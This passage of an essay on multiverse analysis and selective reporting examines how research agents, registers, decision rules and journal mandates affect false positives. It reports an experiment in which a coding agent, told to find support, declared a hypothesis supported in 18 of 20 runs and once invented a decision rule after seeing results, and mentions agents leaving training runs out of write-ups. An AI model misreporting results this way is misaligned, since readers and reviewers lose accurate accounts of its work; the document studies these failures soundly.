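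| Errors common to all specifications | Faulty test scores | Placebo tests and independently collected data | Finding or collecting that data |
| The written verdict | Reporting mixed results as support | A fixed decision rule | Less room for judgement |
| The literature cited | Ending a search once it turns up support | A fixed pool of documents and a search log | Assembling the pool |

### Choices made before the grid

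A grid starts from an existing data set, so it can't vary anything that happened earlier. Suppose the school district in the invented tutoring study tests its pupils in five equal batches. It runs all 32 specifications after each batch and stops as soon as the joint test is significant. The final report contains every specification, but if tutoring has no effect, five looks at the 5% level will produce a false positive about 14% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the district would have to use a threshold of about .016 at each look, which means it would need more pupils to detect the same effect.

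The choice of measures also comes before the grid. When Steegen et al. reanalysed the fertility surveys, they varied the rule for estimating when a woman's next period would start. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point out that the original researchers could have followed the women up and recorded when it did start. No choice of specification can make up for those missing dates. Gao and Xiao also acknowledge that their system can't recover unrecorded decisions about data collection or show that a measure captures what it is supposed to.

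Harder (2020), in *The Multiverse of Methods*, proposed extending the multiverse to these earlier decisions by comparing real studies that collected their data in different ways. The example uses 19 studies that looked for racial bias in people's errors and reaction times when making shooting decisions. Changing the statistical model usually changed the estimate much less than switching to another study did. Some of the variation between studies must be chance, because the smallest had only 38 participants. The studies also differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to one decision.

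A cleaner comparison would run every version of the experiment. Five design decisions with two options each give 32 versions. With 200 participants per version, at $5 a person, running them all would cost $32,000, far more than a multiverse of regressions on existing data.

### Twenty projects and one publication

Suppose an agent tests 20 false hypotheses on separate data sets. It runs a complete multiverse for each and applies a valid joint test at the 5% level. The chance that at least one test is significant is

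1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The agent's operator can publish that project and drop the others. The published multiverse would be complete and accurate, and it might look convincing, because a chance pattern in one data set tends to show up in most specifications. At less than $100 per multiverse, all 20 would cost less than $2,000.

A stricter standard for each project reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each false hypothesis had only a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass would still be 18%.

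People already choose which projects to report. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites a 2014 study in which Annie Franco and colleagues examined experiments run through an American survey programme. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results, and 40 points more likely to publish them. Franco and colleagues could measure this because the programme had a record of every experiment.

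The same thing can happen across a field without any one person selecting. A database of reused natural experiments lists 62 papers on a single pilot of new short-selling rules for some American stocks. A multiverse for one of them doesn't account for the other 61, or for any unpublished tests. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* looked for signs of this problem and found mixed evidence. Claims from heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average. But among papers on the same experiment, the share of specifications that kept the published sign was 2.4 percentage points lower for every ten earlier papers (p = .013). That difference is small and could arise because later papers study more distant effects.

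Requiring a multiverse might even increase selection among projects. Rohrer and her co-authors warn that researchers may leave out multiverses that don't support their conclusions. If journals favour robust curves, a researcher with a fragile one has a reason to abandon the project and start another.

The direct remedy is a register in which researchers enter every project before the agent sees the data. Readers could then see that the one success came from 20 attempts, about what chance would produce. But the register needs a rule for what counts as a project, because researchers could enter 20 outcomes tested in one data set as one project or as 20. It also needs a way to prevent researchers from running the analysis privately first and registering it only if it works.

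Correcting for the number of registered projects makes real effects harder to detect. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .0025. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at .05 has only about a 41% chance at .0025.

Another option is to repeat the successful test on new data. If a result counts only when it is significant again in the same direction, the chance that any of the 20 false hypotheses passes falls from 64% to about 2.5%. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should use agents to try to falsify claims rather than mainly to produce publishable positive ones. It also notes that agents built for data analysis have no direct access to experiments. An agent can produce 20 analyses quickly, but people may need months to collect the new data.

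### Changing the prompt after seeing the results

A researcher can also report selectively by giving an agent new instructions. Suppose the tutoring agent's first multiverse shows no significant effect. The researcher asks it to look only at pupils with low grades, then only at large schools, and so on until the fifth multiverse is significant. The final report includes every specification in the fifth multiverse but leaves out the first four, which the researcher may honestly think of as drafts. If tutoring has no effect for any of these groups, the chance of at least one significant multiverse could be as high as 23%, although overlap between the groups would lower it.

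The replay correction doesn't solve this problem, because Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude such revisions. Replaying the agent thousands of times with the fifth prompt would measure only the agent's selection, not the researcher's.

Publishing every prompt and grid from the project would at least show readers that there were five attempts. Storing these records costs almost nothing, but reading them takes time, and they don't show what the researcher would have asked if the first results had been different.

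The researcher could get a valid p-value by writing one prompt and sticking to it, or by running the final analysis on data that neither they nor the agent has seen. Gunsilius and colleagues object that specifying the analysis fully in advance or splitting the data would restrict the flexibility that makes agents useful. Splitting also reduces precision. If the full sample has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, half of it has about a 51% chance.

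### Errors common to every specification

The estimate from specification *k* can be written as

estimateₖ = θ + *b* + *e*ₖ

where θ is the true effect, *b* is the error common to all specifications, and *e*ₖ is the error specific to this one. A specification curve shows how much *e*ₖ varies. It gives no information about *b*, and averaging more specifications doesn't reduce *b*.

Suppose the tutors in the invented study had seen the test and practised its questions with their pupils, adding 3 points to every tutored pupil's score without improving their maths. All 32 estimates would rise by about 3 points, so they would range from 2.35 to 7.20 instead of from −0.65 to 4.20. This flaw in the data would make every estimate positive, so the finding would look more robust. Fabricated scores could have the same effect.

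A missing confounder works in a similar way. If families had chosen whether to take part, tutored pupils might have been more motivated to begin with. In a simple linear model,

bias = effect of motivation on scores × difference in motivation between the groups

If one extra point on a motivation scale raises scores by 2 points, and tutored pupils average 1.5 points higher on that scale, the bias is 3 points. Adjusting for other covariates removes this bias only to the extent that they capture motivation.

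These errors lead to selective reporting if researchers look for them only when they dislike the result. A large grid may also discourage checking. Rohrer and her co-authors warn that the sheer number of analyses can create a false sense of certainty, and that critics may find it impossible to examine hundreds of specifications, each with its own flaws.

A placebo test can expose some common errors. In Gao and Xiao's paper J, nearly all the supporting specifications failed one. The published analysis had put nearly all the control group's weight on a single observation. Comparing units with themselves did well on the placebo test and, in a repaired sample, gave an estimate close to zero (p = .76).

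Placebo tests take little computing if data from before the treatment exist, but they detect only errors that are present in the data being tested. The tutoring data would pass, since the pupils' scores were accurate before the tutors saw the test. The district could detect the problem by giving pupils a different test that the tutors hadn't seen, which would require collecting new data.

### When the verdict doesn't follow from the estimates

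A report normally ends by saying whether the results support the hypothesis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested how easily a prompt could change that verdict. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, the data from the immigration study by Breznau and his co-authors and asked whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Each agent ran 20 times with each of three prompts, and in every run it wrote a plan, did its own analyses and drew a conclusion.

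The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
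|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Assigned belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to find support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief seemed to change the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years. With only 20 runs per prompt, none of these individual changes was statistically distinguishable from chance. The average estimate barely moved for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and the small changes in the verdicts could also be due to chance.

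Telling Claude Code to find support changed its verdicts much more than its estimates. The share of its runs that found support rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex changed little on either measure.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Slightly more than half of Claude Code's plans included such a rule under the neutral prompt. When it was instructed to find support, 8 of 20 plans included one, and at least 10 of the 12 without one led to a verdict of support.

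But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs found support, most or all of the eight runs with a rule must have found it too. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. In one run, the agent introduced a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 effects were in the expected direction. A rule therefore offers little protection if the agent writes it and can ignore or replace it.

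The experiment shows that an agent will favour a hypothesis when instructed to, but not that it would do so unprompted. It also covers only one research question, and the second agent largely resisted the same instruction. Evidence on unprompted behaviour is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites work suggesting that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports two case studies in which agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

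Human conclusions don't follow directly from the estimates either. In the original immigration study, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the human teams' conclusions, according to Alizadeh and colleagues.

A reader with the full specification curve could notice an unjustified verdict, but someone who reads only the summary could not. To prevent such verdicts, someone other than the agent can set the decision rule before the analysis, and a script can apply it to the results. This takes almost no compute, but choosing a good rule is difficult. When instructed to find support, Codex more often used rules that accepted a significant result on either of two immigration measures, which gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass. A strict rule can also give the wrong verdict when the data contain a surprise. In paper J, 47% of specifications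 supported the claim, so a rule that required 40% would have passed the paper despite the failed placebo tests. Researchers therefore need to be able to depart from a rule, as long as they report the original verdict and explain the change.

### Selective citation

An agent can also be selective about which earlier studies it cites as context for its result, even if every citation is accurate. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent finds a study that supports a claim, searches for similar ones, opens more supporting studies, and stops before it reaches the evidence against the claim.

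Xiao and colleagues had two language models search for evidence on 200 medical review questions. They varied the order of the studies available for each question but kept the studies the same. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Listing supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

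Their correction estimates what the average would have been across the whole pool of studies. It starts with a predicted score for every study, then uses the studies that the agent read to adjust the average:

corrected average = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) / (*N* *p*ⱼ *s*ⱼ)

Here *m̄* is the average predicted score, *K* is the maximum number of search rounds and *N* is the number of studies in the pool. For each study the agent read, *y*ⱼ is the actual score, *m*ⱼ the predicted score, *p*ⱼ the probability that the agent would choose that study, and *s*ⱼ the probability that the search would reach the round in which the agent read it. The prediction error for a study with a 5% chance of selection counts twice as much as that for one with a 10% chance. Xiao and colleagues then move the result partway back towards the prediction, because a few unlikely choices could otherwise distort it.

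On the medical questions, this reduced the effect of the order by 39% but the average error by only 9%. In 216 searches by a public research agent on other questions, the reductions were 87% and 60%. The method needs a fixed pool of documents and a log of the selection probabilities, and the agent must have some chance of choosing every document. If a fifth of the pool has no chance of being chosen, the method gives only a range, which is 0.4 wide even when the average for the rest is known exactly. Somebody also has to assemble the pool, which is a large part of the work of a systematic review.

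Even a perfect sample of the published literature can mislead, because studies with null results are less likely to be published. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 92% − 36% = 56 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the 36% comes from one project that repeated 100 studies. Chauhan also calculates that AI systems could amplify this distortion by a factor of 2.18, a figure obtained by multiplying three assumed values.

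The mechanism is still plausible. An agent searching for evidence that self-control runs out with use will find many older experiments and reviews that support the idea, and could easily miss the large preregistered study that found little support. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search. A register of all projects could supply the entries, but researchers would have to document their failed projects in usable detail, and few have much reason to spend the time.

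## Should complete reporting be required of research agents?

Journals have good reason to make authors disclose everything their research agents ran, because keeping a log takes almost no effort. They can't sensibly require authors to run every reasonable analysis, since most papers have far too many. For important claims, readers would learn more from a limited grid of analyses chosen by an outsider than from a log alone, provided editors don't set a threshold that the results must meet.

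### What existing rules cover

The rules adopted by journals and preprint servers mostly deal with errors and missing materials. In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. According to *Trust, but Clone the Repo*, those authors must then pass peer review before they can post again. An agent could run 300 analyses and report only the best one, with flawless references, without breaking this rule.

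Rules on replication packages go further. Gao and Xiao describe the journals of INFORMS, a society for operations research and management science, as moving unevenly towards mandatory disclosure of code and data. With those files, a checker can rerun the reported analyses but can't see what was left out. UKSG's *AAAS expands DataSeer partnership to automate research reporting for Science* describes a pilot announced by the *Science* journals, in which software fills in a reporting form from a manuscript's text and editorial staff review it. The software can't find an analysis that the manuscript omits.

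In 2021, Balazs Aczel and colleagues published consensus guidance for organisers on how to conduct and report many-analysts studies, but it doesn't oblige anyone to commission one. None of these rules requires a full multiverse, or even a full log.

Some developers have built a stricter rule into the agent itself. In *OmniScientist* (2026), a research agent that reports two or more p-values must state how many tests it ran and what correction it applied. If it doesn't, the program rejects the work and the agent has to continue until it complies or runs out of steps. As written, the rule misses an agent that runs 90 tests but reports only one p-value.

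### Why cheap analysis strengthens the case for a mandate

The best excuse for not running a multiverse analysis used to be the labour it took, but agents have largely removed that labour for ordinary regressions. They can also log everything they run. Miao and colleagues argue that AI makes the garden of forking paths easier to search but also easier to audit.

A mandate would also remove the disadvantage that authors face when they report fully by choice. An author who volunteers a messy multiverse looks worse than a rival who reports one clean result, so few authors will do so. In a blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman doubts that multiverses will spread widely by choice, because most authors want to convince readers that they have a clear point.

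Cheap analysis also weakens the robustness checks that authors already report. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models an author who can try many tests of a hypothesis and show the editor only the favourable ones. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and a test comes out favourable 80% of the time for a true hypothesis and 5% of the time for a false one. The journal wants three favourable tests. If the tests are independent, the model gives these results:

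| Tests the author can try | Chance that a false hypothesis yields three favourable tests | Chance that a hypothesis with three favourable tests is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 50 | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | 88% | 53% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 50% |

With 200 tries, the editor can learn nothing from the three favourable tests. Real specifications overlap, so it would take more tries to make the tests uninformative, but they still become less informative as the number of tries grows.

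According to Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, an earlier paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculates that economics papers, which commonly report about 50 checks, would need roughly 7,000 to make up for this and keep the rate of false discoveries where it was. The figure depends on how far the cost of testing has fallen. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog summary of the paper, dyb puts the drop at 172-fold, based on one automated reproduction that took 14 minutes and a human one that took 40 hours. The summary says Fishman and Sekeres regard 7,000 as an illustration, not a quota, and want journals to audit a set of specifications that the author committed to beforehand.

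### Letting reviewers choose the checks

In Sekeres's model, the editor can recover the lost information by picking the tests. If the editor draws one test at random from a fixed list and the result is favourable, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises from 50% to 94% (0.8 / 0.85), however many tests the author has tried. Further draws add less when the specifications overlap.

The author has to write the list of analyses before anyone knows the results. The list has to cover the important analytic choices and leave out analyses that test a different claim. If the author writes it after seeing the results, even a result drawn from it at random is still a selected result.

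Miao and colleagues want reviewers to run the Agentic Bootstrap themselves, because a review of the finished paper can't show whether the author chose a sound analysis because of the result it gave. Gao and Xiao suggest starting with voluntary assessments before submission. Editors could later commission assessments themselves and give referees a short list of the choices that change the conclusion. Authors could see and challenge the assessment.

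Outside checks find problems that authors' own checks miss. In five of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, the authors' data contradicted an explicit statement about robustness. One paper stated that clustering standard errors at the level of treatment assignment didn't change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents clustered them that way.

The auditors also have weaknesses. The models that Gao and Xiao compared agreed when the decisive choice had a textbook answer, but not when several significance tests were defensible, which is when an editor would most want help. Gao and Xiao can't yet estimate how often their system raises false alarms. Journals also can't send confidential data to a commercial AI system without consent and suitable safeguards.

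Authors will adapt too. When publishers announced partnerships with an AI refereeing tool, the economist Luis Garicano predicted that authors would run it before submitting, so that "the AI referee will find nothing new". *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) quotes him and also cites a result by Gans that giving every referee the same AI report can make their remaining errors more alike. It may therefore be better to give the report only to the editor or to one referee.

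A more serious danger is an AI reviewer that favours papers agreeing with its own answer. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents a model in which such a reviewer filters out dissenting papers, which could have corrected the AI when it was wrong. Independent agents should therefore supply evidence about a claim and leave the verdict to people.

### One registered analysis

A registered analysis is much easier to interpret than a multiverse, because a valid test chosen in advance keeps the false-positive rate at 5% and nobody has to decide how to summarise hundreds of estimates. It is also feasible when each specification requires training a model.

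*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to studies in which AI agents are the subjects. Running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the prompt, the model, the rules for retrying and how the code reads the answers. A finding that seems to hold across several models may just reflect which combinations the researcher chose to report.

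Registration works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, which found that only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Some reviewers may have looked without saying so. An agent could now make the comparison with little effort.

Hullman mainly objects that a strict requirement would penalise exploratory work. Using data to choose an analysis doesn't invalidate the result if the statistical test accounts for the choice. Much progress in machine learning has come from building benchmarks and studying errors, which researchers can't fully plan in advance.

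Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, offers a compromise for such work. Agents searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts and logged the search. Shin then evaluated the methods they found on data held back until the search was over. The agents could explore freely, and the held-back data helped separate lasting improvements from lucky ones.

### Critique, persuasion and inference

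The case for restraint begins with the purpose of a multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three purposes and think a multiverse serves the first much better than the third.

A multiverse analysis can serve as a critique by showing that a study could easily have come out differently. Steegen et al. used one this way when they reanalyzed the fertility surveys. For this purpose, the specifications don't all need the same estimand, because researchers who are free to choose an estimand might have tried any of the specifications.

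A specification curve can be used to persuade readers that a conclusion is robust. Rohrer used one this way to argue that birth order has little to do with personality. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. Persuasion fails when readers reject the chosen set of specifications. Orben and Przybylski concluded from their specification curve that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues ran their own on the same data sets but looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

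A multiverse used for inference is supposed to answer the research question itself. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that it can when the specifications lack a common estimand. They cite a political science multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas in which results varied widely. Auspurg reanalysed it with one clear estimand and found that many of the models were no longer justified, and that those models had produced much of the variation.

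A mandate therefore has to specify its purpose, because critique calls for a broader grid of specifications than inference does. But the objection doesn't justify reporting only one analysis, because an author who states the estimand can report the specifications that share it and list the others separately.

Hullman worries about what happens when reviewers use robustness scores to filter papers. Reproducing a paper's numbers from its own code is a basic check that the work is what it claims to be. A high share of supportive specifications is a much more debatable sign of quality, and once it affects acceptance, authors will try to increase it. They may neglect theory or measurement, or avoid methods whose benefits are real but uneven. Hullman suggests that such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

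She also shows that a signal's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. She used a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology studies to test whether knowing that a result was significant, or that an exact replication had succeeded, would help a reviewer decide which claims to flag. Both signals helped identify studies with too much noise, but neither improved decisions about whether the effect had the right sign, because a reviewer who trusted every sign would already be right 78% of the time. A journal that wants to use the share of supportive specifications should have to show what that share predicts.

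### Would authors report only the checks that pass?

A real effect can easily fail a few checks. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, it will pass all 20 only 12% of the time. The chance is higher if the checks overlap, but an author whose readers expect a perfect record still has a reason to leave out the failures.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* found a pattern consistent with this. For each of the 324 papers, an agent picked the four to six choices that most threatened the main claim. The authors did not discuss 42% of those choices.

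This doesn't show that the authors ran the checks and hid them. They may have considered the choice routine, run out of space or never thought of it. Also, an agent decided which choices counted as threatening. Some of the cases Gao and Xiao found among their ten papers are more suggestive. In one, a null result from an earlier public version was missing from the published version. They don't infer intent from this either, since analyses often change during review.

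Missing explanations are still a useful guide to where a reviewer should look. When authors in the ten papers identified an important choice and explained it, the assessment often supported them. Gao and Xiao propose that authors list the main alternatives they considered but did not use, with a brief reason for each. This would take little effort, although authors could still leave out the alternatives that worried them most.

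A log or an outsider's grid of specifications would reveal some of the missing checks, but either would do little to reduce the motive for omitting them, which depends on how editors treat imperfect results.

### How readers might misread the results

Readers may mistake the share of specifications that support a claim for the probability that the claim is true. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", citing a 2022 survey of multiverse charts by Brian Hall and colleagues.

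The eight-specification version of the invented tutoring study shows why this is wrong. Three of the eight estimates, or 38%, are positive and significant. If the extreme scores are typing errors, only the four specifications that drop them are valid, and none of their estimates is significant. If the scores are genuine, three of the other four estimates are significant. The 38% is the average of the two cases, weighted by how many specifications the author happened to include for each.

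Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result in the grid as possible, without assuming that common results are more likely. That makes sense only if every specification is justified, and it gives an author with mixed results very little to say. Interactive charts can help by letting readers remove specifications they reject, but readers then have to judge more of the specifications themselves.

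These warnings rest mainly on reasoning and on mistakes people are known to make with ordinary statistics. An experiment could test them by giving reviewers versions of the same paper that report a single estimate, a percentage or a full specification curve, and comparing their conclusions. Journals should find out which format misleads reviewers least before they make multiverse analyses compulsory.

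### Three draft rules

| | Log every run | Grid fixed by a third party | Run every reasonable specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Usually under $100 for regressions with data and code; about $1,600 for 100 small training runs | Out of reach for most papers |
| Burden on reviewers | Long records, though an audit agent can search them | A few decisive forks to judge | Potentially billions of results |
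| Easiest way to game it | Search on an unmonitored machine | Try the auditor's tool on many projects and submit the best | Define "reasonable" to suit the claim |

Full enumeration is the weakest of these rules. Most papers have too many combinations of options to run, so an author could comply only by shortening the list of choices. The rule's effect would then depend on who writes the list. Having a third party set the grid would settle that openly and use far fewer resources.

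A logging requirement is the easiest rule to justify because it applies equally to regressions and trained models. It would have revealed the repeated training runs that Epoch AI's agents left out of their write-ups or barely mentioned. Dishonest authors can evade it, but if the author is honest, the log will show any results the agent leaves out.

A third-party grid can show how a result changes under analyses the agent never ran, which the agent's log can't. If the tutoring agent never tried dropping the extreme scores, even a complete log wouldn't show that the benefit depends on them. Journals could commission grids for a random tenth of submissions rather than for every paper. For 1,000 submissions, the model fees would be $5,600, at the $56 typical of Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, and people would also need time to judge the options. Authors wouldn't know in advance whether their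 papers would be audited.

Editors could reject a paper for a missing log, as they might for missing data, but treat a low share of supportive specifications as a reason to ask questions. Authors could then report a fragile result without automatically losing the publication, so they would have less reason to hide it.
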